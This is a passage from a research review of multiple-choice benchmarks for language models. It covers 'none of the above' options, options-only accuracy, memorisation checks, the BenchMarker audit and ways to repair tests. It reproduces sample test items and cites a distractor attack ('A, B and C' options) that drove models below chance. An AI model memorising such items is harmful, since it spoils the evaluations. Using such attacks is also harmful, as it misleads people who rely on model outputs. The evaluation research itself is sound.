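*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), a study of Jev and other models that choose from lists, found that the choice of distractors matters more than popularity. The only correct choice in each list was "none of the above". When the distractors came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models picked it in 93% to 100% of lists. With a question's own distractors, they picked it in 79% to 88% of lists from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, but in only 7% to 37% of lists from a dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases.

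The plausibility of the wrong choices explains much of the difference between these results. With the same option available, the same models can perform almost perfectly or very poorly, depending on how plausible the other choices are. MMLU's distractors and the names in Abdallah and colleagues' questions are plausible by design. Random choices, which these models easily rejected when "none" was available, resemble the irrelevant sentences in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

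A model's confidence is a poor indicator that the correct answer is missing. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, average confidence was still 0.74 to 0.87 on the court cases, where every choice was wrong, when "none of the above" was not offered. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) describes the same problem in six models that answer questions about videos. Removing the correct answer hardly changed their confidence, and they gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero.

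### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong option

A model can also work out the right answer but not choose "none" when that answer is missing from the list. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) assessed the reasoning and the choice of option separately in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, using 300 school mathematics problems and 300 short texts that require a deduction from several facts. The last of five options was "Something else", which was always correct in one condition. Trained students checked each model's reasoning by hand.

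| Model | Mathematics: correct reasoning | Mathematics: chose "something else" | Short texts: correct reasoning | Short texts: chose "something else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 97.7% | 41.8% | 83.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 16.7% | 37.7% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.7% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 54.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

GPT-3.5 solved 80% of the mathematics problems correctly but chose the correct option in 17%, so its failure must lie in the last step, choosing an option. Song and colleagues found that models often picked the number closest to their own result, or kept recalculating to reach one of the listed numbers.

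GPT-4o had no such difficulty, and it didn't overuse the option, since it still scored 91.3% in mathematics when "something else" was always wrong. A model that reads all the options together therefore doesn't necessarily avoid "none". These experiments date from late 2024.

On the short texts, though, GPT-4o chose the correct option twice as often as it reasoned correctly. A model that reaches a wrong answer and finds no match for it among the options will also choose "something else". A high score on such questions can come from faulty reasoning, so it isn't good evidence that the model understood the text.

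The experiment with these short texts is the closest to a reading test. Raman and colleagues' benchmarks include RACE, but their selection rates combine it with other datasets. Neither group inserted the same irrelevant phrase into many reading questions, as Lin and colleagues did with their magnet options, so we can't tell from their results whether a language model that has read the passage would still favour "A, B and C".

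### The wording of the option

When Song and colleagues replaced "something else" with "none of the above" in the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 chose the correct option almost twice as often (32.3% against 16.7%). With eleven options instead of five, the difference nearly vanished (12.0% against 11.3%). They tested only GPT-3.5, so the result suggests that wording can matter but doesn't establish how large its effect usually is.

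Tam and colleagues compared four wordings of the "none of the above" option on three models. On average, the models chose "Answer not found" in 24% of the questions where it was correct and "None of the above" in 37%. "None of the above" worked best for Llama, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did better with a phrase that said no option was correct.

The option's position can also change its literal meaning. Abdallah and colleagues put "none of the above" at a random place in the list. As option A it has nothing above it, and as option B it rules out only A. People usually understand what the writer meant, but a model that takes the words literally could reasonably reject the option when it is the intended answer, or accept it when it isn't. Raman and colleagues avoided the problem by writing "No other option is correct", which means the same thing anywhere in the list.

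### How the evaluator obtains the answer

Some of the measured preference may come from the scoring method. Abdallah and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D immediately after the word "Answer:" and rescaled them to add up to 100%. Guo and colleagues showed with their forecasting prompt that a rescaled score can look normal even when the model is about to write something else.

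Answering the quoted question instead of forecasting was only one cause of the low probability on the permitted answers. Guo and colleagues found that the prompt for Mistral and Falcon lacked a final space, so the most probable next token was often just the space. Starting the reply for the model ("Out of 100 such readers, about") raised the typical probability on the permitted answers from below half to above half in all nine models tested with that prompt.

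Their experiments didn't include "none of the above", so the warning applies here only by extension. Abdallah and colleagues' prompt ends in "Answer:", which should help. They repeated part of their study with a second scoring method and got similar results, but that part didn't include "none of the above". An evaluator could check the "none of the above" condition by comparing the top letter with the answer the model writes.

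Scoring the text of each option instead of its letter creates another problem. Holtzman and colleagues (2021), cited by Guo and colleagues, found that generic phrases receive more probability because they are common, whether or not they are good answers. "None of the above" is a stock phrase, so its likelihood as text may have little to do with whether the model would identify it as the correct answer.

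Written answers can also fail. Tam and colleagues limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, so a model that keeps recalculating because its result isn't listed could run out of space before naming a letter. Mistral 7B may have had this problem. It scored 16.8%, well below chance, when "none of the above" was a distractor. Choosing "none" too often can't explain many of those errors, because the model chose it only 8.3% of the time when it was correct. Unfinished or unreadable replies are a more likely explanation.

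### How people compare

People also find these questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014) in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. The students' score fell by about a third, compared with just over half for the 28 models, but the two groups answered different questions, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. Huang and Trevisan found that university students also had difficulty when "all of the above" was the correct answer.

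A student who recognises that the listed options are wrong can correctly choose "none of the above" without knowing the right answer, much as GPT-4o could choose "something else" after faulty reasoning. This is one of the main objections to using "none of the above" in educational testing.

Defenders of "none of the above" argue that it can make a test more accurate when it is a distractor. Tam and colleagues support this view by citing Jonsdottir and colleagues (2021), who studied both "none of the above" and "all of the above". They also cite Rich and Johanson (1990), who found that questions with "none of the above" were about as reliable as questions without it (0.865 against 0.828, where 1 is perfect consistency) and separated strong from weak students about equally well (0.581 against 0.584).

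Making "none of the above" the correct answer increased the separation between stronger and weaker language models. Tam and colleagues measured this with a discrimination index, the share of the top 27% of models that answer a question correctly minus the same share for the bottom 27%. In science and mathematics, the index rose from 0.374 on the original questions to 0.469 when "none of the above" was correct.

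A test that produces a larger gap between models doesn't necessarily measure their knowledge better. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B both scored 80.2% on the original questions. When "none of the above" was correct, Claude 3 Haiku scored 20.6% and Gemma 2 9B 38.5%.

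## Answering from the options alone: superficial cue or reasonable inference

Large language models often beat chance when given only the options. ELECTRA also did this on RACE++ while scoring each option separately, so it must have learned what correct options tend to look like. A large language model processes all the options together, so it could also infer what the question probably was. That takes knowledge and reasoning, and researchers disagree about whether such success reveals a flaw. Most of their evidence comes from knowledge tests without passages, so it supports only limited conclusions about reading tests.

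### Four routes to the correct option

A model may remember the answer from training (memory). It may favour an option because of its length, wording or plausibility (a single-option feature). It may compare the options and pick one that stands out (comparison). Or it may infer the missing question from the options and answer it (reconstruction).

An invented reading item shows how each route could work. In the passage, Mrs Okafor closes her bakery an hour early on Thursdays. Her neighbours think business is bad, but she is taking the unsold bread to a night shelter, which sometimes refuses deliveries after six. The question is why she closes early, and the options are:

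- A. She has too few customers
- B. She runs out of flour
- C. She takes unsold bread to a shelter that may refuse late deliveries
- D. Her oven keeps breaking down

| Route | How a model could arrive at C | A change that would interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | It recalls from training that C is correct | Write a new item in the same style |
| Single-option feature | C is the longest option and contains the cautious word "may" | Shorten C to "She helps a shelter" |
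| Comparison | A, B and D are business problems, and C is a good deed | Replace A, B and D with other good deeds |
| Reconstruction | The options suggest the question "Why does the baker close early?", and a school story is more likely to be about a good deed than a broken oven | Use distractors that answer different questions about the baker |

All four routes lead to C, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the model took. The changes don't fully separate the routes either, because new distractors affect both comparison and reconstruction. If the passage said instead that the oven had broken, all four routes would still lead to C, which would then be wrong.

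Reconstructing the question from the options is less useful in a reading test than in a knowledge test. A model that correctly infers a science question can answer it from what it learned in training, but after inferring the question about Mrs Okafor it still has to guess what the passage says. When Liusie and colleagues gave ELECTRA the question and options from RACE++ but no passage, it scored 57.3%, so even perfect reconstruction of every question would have taken it only to about that level.

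### Testing for each route

The division into routes comes from *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024). The paper tested four open models: Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion), Mixtral and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). The questions came from MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most likely continuation of a short text). Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples.

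In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, models given only the options beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer. The largest margin was 33 points, on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 scored 58.5%. Larger versions of Llama 2 did better than smaller ones.

HellaSwag is unusual because people wrote the correct continuations and a model wrote the distractors, so the two may differ in style. T5, an older language model, reached 72.1% on HellaSwag after training on the options alone. The same training on ARC left T5 close to the baseline. Balepur and colleagues infer that the larger models' success on ARC comes from what they learned in pretraining, not from statistical patterns in the dataset. However, T5 may have missed the subtler patterns.

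To test whether models had memorized the answers, researchers showed them the question but nothing that distinguished the options. They either put the correct answer's text in all four options, left all four blank, or removed the list. A model could then know the right letter only by remembering it. Accuracy exceeded the baseline only once, and barely.

This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the answer letters. But a model that had memorised the text of the correct option would also fail this test, and could still use that memory when given four different options.

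Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested whether models had memorised the text of a four-option exam for Ukrainian judges that has been public since 2024. He hid one distractor and asked the model to supply it word for word. The examiner invented that wording, so knowing the law isn't enough to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of the distractors almost exactly and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%, which suggests that both had seen some of the exam. But with the question hidden, neither model did better on the items whose distractors it had reproduced than on the rest. There were few such items, and the margin of error for Gemini runs from 20 points worse to 14 points better, so a moderate effect of memory is still possible.

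To test single-option features, Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. They converted the replies into a score comparable to ordinary accuracy. A model that called every option false got 0.25, the expected score for a random guess. If it rejected the correct option but accepted another, it got 0. If it accepted the correct option, it got 1 divided by the number of options it accepted, so 0.5 if it accepted two.

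On ARC and MMLU, the three models compared scored lower when given one option at a time than when given all four together. (The comparison excludes Falcon, which did very badly at the true/false task.) Balepur and colleagues take this as a sign that the models also used relations between the options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time, so comparing options may not have helped them there.

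The true/false score probably understates how much a model can infer from single options, because it ignores how confident the model is. Suppose a model gives the correct option a 90% chance of being true and one distractor 60%. It accepts both and scores 0.5, although picking the more probable option would give the right answer. For reading tests, ELECTRA's options-only score on RACE++, almost 17 points above chance, better indicates how much a model trained on single options can infer from them.

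### Inferring the missing question

To test whether models reconstruct the missing question, Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was about the same as with the options alone. Replacing the model's question with a random one from the test set lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. This suggests that the models used the questions they wrote, although the random questions may also have misled them. Writing a question first and answering directly from the options tended to succeed on the same items, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

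Some of the inferred questions were close to the originals. One ARC item asks which object will decay fastest: a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle or an apple core. Mixtral wrote a question about which of these is most likely to be biodegradable and chose the apple core.

A model can also infer the wrong question from the options and still choose the right answer. Falcon generated a question about which system produces hormones, when the original was about which system keeps the body at its normal temperature. The endocrine system is the correct answer to both. But when the options were aluminium, copper, plastic and water, Llama 2 generated a question about the best conductor and chose copper, when the original question was which was least likely to conduct electricity.

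The researchers then checked by hand 100 questions that Llama 2 had written for ARC items, half from items it got right and half from items it got wrong. For the items it got right, 43 of its 50 questions could be answered from the options, and 42% of those 43 had the same meaning as the original question. For the items it got wrong, none did.

These matches don't prove that the model inferred the question before it chose an option. It could have picked the apple core as the only object that isn't a container, then written a question to fit that answer. Questions written this way would often match the original when the pick was correct and almost never when it was wrong, which is the pattern in the results.

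Balepur and colleagues conclude that inferring the question from the options explains part of the models' accuracy and that superficial cues may explain the rest. They did not measure how much each contributes, which would be difficult because a model can reach the same answer by several routes. Two years later, Zotos and colleagues still say it is unclear exactly how models do so well without the question.

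### Whether reasoning helps

If models mostly reconstruct the question, they should do better when they can reason before answering. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested this with 12 models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran every model with and without step-by-step reasoning on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA.

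Reasoning significantly raised options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. With the question included, it helped in 25 combinations according to the paper's results section and 27 according to its introduction. Some of the options-only results were:

| Model | ARC, no reasoning | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
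| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |

Without reasoning, the models scored far above the 25% chance level from the options alone, so most of their success doesn't depend on writing out an argument. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only accuracy only slightly. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option usually lowered accuracy by a few points, but every model tested still scored well above chance.

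Ovcharov found something similar. When he told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step, its accuracy with the question hidden went from 34.3% to 38.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the question was shown, the gain was clear, from 73.8% to 80.5%.

On ARC and MMLU, the models scored much higher with the question than without it. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored only slightly higher with the question unless they reasoned first. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these models' ordinary scores may come from cues in the options. But seeing a question also adds little to a model's score when the question is too hard for it, and a model can get similar totals with and without the questions by answering different items correctly. Researchers would have to compare the answers item by item to find out whether the question mattered.

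Raman and colleagues report a stronger link between reasoning and options-only success. Every model they tested wrote out its reasoning from the options alone, and even the weakest reasoning model beat the strongest non-reasoning model. The best, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above chance across the benchmarks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical tasks with two options per question, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80%.

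However, the models in this comparison differ in much more than whether they are reasoning models. Balepur and colleagues (2025) switched reasoning on and off in the same model, so their study is better evidence about the effect of reasoning.

### What models write when the question is missing

Balepur and colleagues also read 180 of the arguments that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B wrote when they saw only the options from ARC. They sorted the models' strategies into five kinds: recalling facts, eliminating false options, naming patterns among the options, guessing the question and using shallow cues. Most arguments relied on the first four. In one that used a shallow cue, a model chose 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number.

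Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers. In the paper's statistical model for ARC, an argument that used one had about half the odds of being correct. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure.

When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, its guess matched only 9% and 13% of the time. As with Llama 2, the model may have chosen the option first and then guessed a question to fit it. The same uncertainty affects *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a tool that counts an item solved from its options as a shortcut only if the inferred question does not match the original.

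A model's written argument may not show how it chose its answer, so Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. The models usually gave the same answer whether they answered directly or reasoned first. GPT-5 identified the model's chosen option from its argument more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted something odd in 42 items, such as a duplicate of the correct option, the models either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

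A model that chose by a cue and justified the choice afterwards could pass the first two checks. The third shows that models mention conspicuous changes such as a duplicate, but they may not mention something much less conspicuous, such as a slight preference for careful wording. The researchers treat the arguments only as "soft evidence".

Changing the options gives firmer evidence. One item asks which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, and its written reasoning was that this was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the strategy failed, as expected from that reasoning, and Gemini chose the glass bottle. This is a single example, however.

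### How the options affect success

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, so random guessing gets 10% right on average instead of 25%. Raman and colleagues compared the two benchmarks on the chance-corrected scale, where 0 is the score expected from guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

Most models without special reasoning training did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but they still scored between 0.05 and 0.10, which with ten options means an accuracy of 14.5% to 19%. The two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro, and reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than the other models did from MMLU's. Extra distractors lower the chance of a lucky guess, but they also give a model more text from which to infer the question, which may be why they didn't stop models from answering from the options alone.

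Adding "none of the above" brought options-only accuracy closer to chance on most datasets, but the remaining options may have been just as informative as before. Reasoning models chose "none" in about 56% of these questions. It was correct in a quarter of them regardless of which option a model preferred, so those choices were right about 25% of the time. Only the other 44% of choices could beat chance, so the models' advantage would have shrunk by more than half even if every cue had remained.

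Models can answer from the options alone only if the options contain some information. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, the options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to numbered statements in the question. When Ovcharov hid the questions, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance.

On the Ukrainian exam, where each option makes its own legal claim, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% without the question, even though Ovcharov had already removed the items that another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could usually answer from the options alone. But DeepSeek R1, which also reasons before it answers, got little from the options, scoring only 1.5 points above what its preference for certain letters would have earned.

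Llama 3.1 8B shows why the correction for letters is important. The model scored 29.2%, apparently above chance, but it chose A for 92% of the items, and A was correct more often than any other letter. It was probably not using the wording of the options at all.

### The dispute over what success shows

Raman and colleagues call accuracy that depends on access to the options "exploitation". The case for treating options-only success as a flaw can be set out in three steps:

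1. A test score should reflect the ability the test claims to measure.
2. A model can't use that ability when the question and any passage are missing.
3. Accuracy above chance must then come from something else, which may also inflate the score on the complete test.

Balepur and colleagues (2025) reject the second step for knowledge tests. A model that knows which materials decay can use that knowledge to infer the question about the apple core and then answer it. Students with partial knowledge reason similarly. High options-only accuracy can therefore reflect the knowledge the test is meant to measure, and doesn't by itself prove that the items or the model are faulty.

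Raman and colleagues reply with the good point that people rarely give a model a list of answers to choose from. They cite a study of real conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. Inferring an answer from the options may be clever, but a model can't do it when the question is open. A score that depends on it will overstate how well the model does without options.

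In a reading test, the second step is much harder to reject. The test is meant to measure whether a model can use the passage, and a model can't use a passage it hasn't seen. It bypasses that skill whether it notices that C is the longest option or skilfully reconstructs the question about Mrs Okafor and reasons carefully about what bakers do on Thursdays.

Defenders of the models can still question the third step. Balepur and colleagues cite earlier work on sentence pairs by Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), which found that a model's success with only part of the input doesn't mean it is bad at the full task. People also form expectations from the options before they read, and we don't take this as evidence that they can't read.

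Even if a model answers correctly from the options alone by reasonable inference rather than a superficial cue, the question is flawed as a test of reading. If a model scores 90% with the passage and 55% without it, the passage must have changed a wrong answer to a right one on at least 35% of the questions. On the questions it gets right both times, we can't tell from the score whether it read the passage. To judge the model, we need to know whether it changes its answer when the passage contradicts its guess.

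With combined options, a reasonable inference can still give the wrong answer. In the library example, a model that sees only the options can infer that the question is about library services. The three services listed are all common, so "all of the above" is a sensible choice, but it is wrong if the notice offers only books. A model that simply favours the phrase could make the same choice, and its options-only accuracy would be identical. The two studies by Balepur and colleagues and the one by Raman and colleagues don't report options-only results for "all of the above" separately, so we can't tell from them which explanation is more common.

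## What the biases do to benchmark scores and how tests can be repaired

If a model can often find the correct option without the passage, its score on a reading test is hard to interpret. The usual interpretation rests on a short argument:

1. A model's score rises with the number of questions it answers correctly.
2. To answer a question correctly, a model has to read the passage.
3. The score therefore measures how well the model reads.

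Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability a test is meant to measure. Accuracy is by definition the share of questions answered correctly, but using it to measure comprehension assumes that a model answers correctly only when it has understood the question. That is never quite true, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. The chance correction allows for random guessing but not for answer-option bias. If long options are correct more often than chance, a model that favours them will score above 25% on the questions it hasn't understood, while the correction is still based on 25%.

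A bias can also lower a score. A model that would otherwise choose the option the passage supports loses the point if the bias makes it score "all of the above" higher. Whether a bias helps or harms overall depends on how often the favoured kind of option is correct in that test.

### Why options-only accuracy can't be subtracted

On RACE-H, BERT scored 64.7% after training on complete questions and 45.3% after training on the options alone. The 19.4-point difference is not necessarily the contribution of reading, because the two models may have answered different questions correctly.

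Let F be the first accuracy, O the second and B the share of questions that both models got right. B can't be larger than the smaller of the two accuracies. It also can't be smaller than F + O − 100%, because the two sets of correct answers have to fit into one test. So:

64.7% + 45.3% − 100% = 10.0% ≤ B ≤ 45.3%

| Questions answered correctly | If the overlap is smallest | If the overlap is largest |
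|---|---|---|
| By both models | 10.0% | 45.3% |
| Only after complete training | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Only after options-only training | 35.3% | 0% |
| By neither | 0% | 35.3% |

Subtraction therefore gives the smallest possible share of questions that only the fully trained model got right. The true share could be almost three times as large. If success on one version were independent of success on the other, the overlap would be 29.3% (64.7% × 45.3%). It is probably higher, since some questions are easy either way.

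Lucky guesses add to the uncertainty. If each model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among four options, the scores imply that the fully trained model knew 52.9% of the answers and the other model 27.1%. These add up to only 80%, so the two models may have known the answers to entirely different questions.

Researchers could replace the bounds with an exact figure by publishing each model's answer to every question. That would still not show how the fully trained model reached the answers in the overlap, because it may have used the passage even on questions it could have guessed.

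### Inflated scores, altered rankings and failure on new wording

A bias can affect a comparison between models. In an invented example, model P understands 60% of the questions in a test and guesses evenly on the rest. Model Q understands only 55%, but uses the wording of the options to answer 45% of the rest correctly. A model's score is r + (1 − r)g, where r is the share of questions it understands and g is its success rate on the rest.

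| Model and test | r | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, any of the tests | 60% | 25% | 70% |
| Q, original test | 55% | 45% | 75% |
| Q, options without useful cues | 55% | 25% | 66% |
| Q, options with misleading cues | 55% | 5% | 57% |

The cues inflate Q's score on the original test by about 9 points. Its guesses beat chance by 20 points, but the inflation is smaller because Q needs the cues on fewer than half the questions. This still puts Q ahead of P, although P is better at reading comprehension.

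Inflated scores don't always change a ranking. If P used the same cues as effectively as Q does, it would score 78% and stay ahead. Both scores would overstate reading ability, but the better reader would still rank first.

The last two rows show a separate problem, which appears only when someone else writes the options. Q's score falls by 9 or 18 points even though its reading hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues' attack with "A, B and C" is a real example of misleading wording, and it lowered the scores of five of their six models to below chance.

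### An audit of 12 benchmarks

In February 2026, Balepur and colleagues released BenchMarker, a tool for finding flawed questions automatically. It uses language models as judges to check for three problems: questions that appear online, shortcuts, and writing errors. The writing rubric has 19 rules from research on nursing exams, including rules against "all of the above", "none of the above" and options that list combinations of answers.

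BenchMarker detects shortcuts by giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the options without the question. Each model reasons step by step, picks an option and guesses the question. A judge compares the guess with the real question. BenchMarker labels the item a shortcut, by majority vote among the three models, if they pick the correct option but their guess doesn't match the real question. If the guess does match, BenchMarker treats the correct answer as a reasonable inference.

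The researchers checked the judges against human labels. The table compares the strongest judges with a rule that always gives the more common label:

| Flaw | Items or labels | Judge | Judge's accuracy | Same label every time | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 271 | GPT-5 | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Appears online | 229 | GPT-5 with Google | 71% | 54% | 0.44 |
| Writing error, research benchmarks | 3,419 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |
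| Writing error, student exams | 4,123 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 93% | 0.33 |

Agreement on shortcuts is good, close to the 84% agreement between two human annotators. But the annotators judged only whether the two questions matched. They couldn't observe how the model had chosen its option, so the check doesn't establish that a mismatch means the model relied on a superficial cue. For example, Falcon's question about hormones didn't match the original question about body temperature, but the endocrine system was a sensible answer to it.

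On student exams, the judge was right less often than a rule that never reports an error, because errors were rare and the judge raised too many false alarms. This result matters for RACE, which also comes from exams.

The audit took up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models solved 83% of questions from the options alone, but BenchMarker labelled only 6% (about 25 of 409) as shortcuts. It labelled 12% of questions as shortcuts on MMLU and 31% on HellaSwag.

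With the question visible, accuracy averaged 73% on items with shortcuts and 77% on the others across the 12 benchmarks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if shortcuts inflated scores, but it doesn't rule out inflation. A question that is hard to reconstruct from its options may also be harder to answer, and accuracy on the shortcut items might have been even lower without the cue.

Removing the shortcut items did not change the ranking of ten models. No model's average score moved by more than half a point, so models further apart than that were unlikely to change places. Removing questions with two or more writing errors moved models by up to two places, a bigger change than removing the same number of questions at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth.

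Balepur and colleagues conclude that researchers should fix writing errors first. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the ten models tested, also judged whether questions broke seven of the 19 writing rules. If it tends to flag questions it misreads, removing those questions would favour it. A second audit with judges from outside the ten models could test this.

None of the 12 benchmarks consists of reading passages like those in RACE. They test mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense, where inferring the question can be a fair use of knowledge. In a reading test, inferring the question bypasses the passage, so the 83% would be the more relevant kind of figure.

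### Removing questions that a model can guess

The obvious repair is to delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov tried this in August 2026 with the Ukrainian judges' exam, which has 11,990 usable questions. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for each question, in eight random orders. Haiku picked the correct option 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

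The successes were concentrated in certain questions. Haiku solved 1,419 questions in all eight attempts, while random guessing would be expected to do so on about 0.2, and it never solved another 3,517. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku solved at least five times. Random guessing would reach that threshold on 2.7% of questions, so the filter should have removed few good questions by accident. It kept 8,128 questions, or 67.8% of the exam.

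On the questions that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options, but the result didn't hold for stronger models:

| Model | Options-only accuracy after filtering | Expected from position habit | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
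| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The third column corrects for a preference for certain letters. For each letter, Ovcharov multiplied the share of questions on which a model picks it by the share on which it is correct, then added the four products. For Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always picks A, that letter contributes 26.7 of the 28.7 points.

Fourteen of the 18 models that took no part in the filtering scored within about 3 points of this baseline. The filter worked, or was unnecessary, for most of them, but it failed for the models that researchers would most want to test. It did identify a real weakness in the exam, since 11 of the first 12 outside models scored between 52% and 79% on a sample of the rejected questions using only the options.

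Ovcharov draws his conclusion from one exam and one filtering model, and he recommends filtering with several models from different companies. That would remove more questions, and RACE could lose many, since the screen that Eltahir and colleagues used flagged 64.4% of its questions.

Filtering also makes the exam harder. With the question visible, Llama 3.3 70B scored 79.0% on the sampled rejected questions and 54.0% on those that Ovcharov kept. Models whose blind choices resembled Haiku's tended to lose more options-only accuracy, because the filter keeps questions on which Haiku's favourite option is wrong. The correlation was 0.89 over 12 models, but only 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers mostly don't depend on the options.

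Filtering out items that a model answers correctly without seeing the question can turn a bias towards combined options into a bias against them. Suppose 100 items include "all of the above", which is correct in 50 of them, and the filtering model always picks it. The filter deletes those 50 items. "All of the above" is wrong in all the items that remain, so a model can gain points by never choosing it.

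### Rewriting the wrong options

Researchers can replace a question's distractors instead of discarding the question. MMLU-Pro did this on a large scale, using language models to write additional distractors for MMLU. The ten models in the BenchMarker study averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, which was designed to be harder.

According to BenchMarker's judges, some of that fall comes from bad questions. The share with shortcuts stayed at 12%, but the share with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the correct answer is "zero" and a new distractor is "does not change". A model that picks the distractor is marked wrong even though its answer is correct.

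GoldenSwag, a revision of HellaSwag, had a similar trade-off. The share of questions with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of unequal length fell from 52% to 43%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. Balepur and colleagues also gave three language models the errors found in TruthfulQA questions and asked for corrections. Between 26% and 32% of the rewritten questions were free of errors, while 56% to 68% had a new error. All these figures come from the same automatic judges, which agree only moderately with people on writing errors.

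Ovcharov tried distractors that are true statements of law, taken from the correct answers to other questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy when shown only the options fell from 38.6% to 16.8% on 197 questions, while its accuracy with the question visible fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. He calls the result useless because an adversary can still get information from a reliably wrong model by avoiding whatever it picks.

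That objection seems too strong. Someone who rules out Sonnet's choice and guesses among the other three options would be right (100% − 16.8%) / 3 = 27.7% of the time, less than 3 points above chance. A cleverer method might do better, but on these figures the new distractors reveal much less about the correct answer than the old ones did. A fairer worry is that the new distractors penalise Sonnet for its own preferences, so its score may no longer be comparable with another model's.

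A language model may recognise distractors that it wrote itself. When Sonnet wrote the distractors, it picked the correct option without seeing the question on 38.1% of 113 questions, compared with 27.4% with the original distractors. The margins of error overlap, so this is only a hint. Still, it is easy to have one company's model write the distractors and test models from other companies.

### A hundred options

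Increasing the number of options from four to a hundred lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 1%. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, tested this approach with a Korean spelling task in which a model had to find the one incorrect sentence in a list. They ran each of 30 incorrect sentences 1,000 times at every list length, with new correct sentences and a new order each time.

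The last column of the table is a calculation added here for comparison. It assumes that each correct sentence has the same independent chance of misleading the model. Going from 3 distractors to 99 multiplies their number by 33, so the predicted accuracy is the four-option accuracy raised to the power of 33.

| Model | 4 options | 100 options | Predicted for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 67% |
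| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 41% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 2% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 8% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 0.1% |

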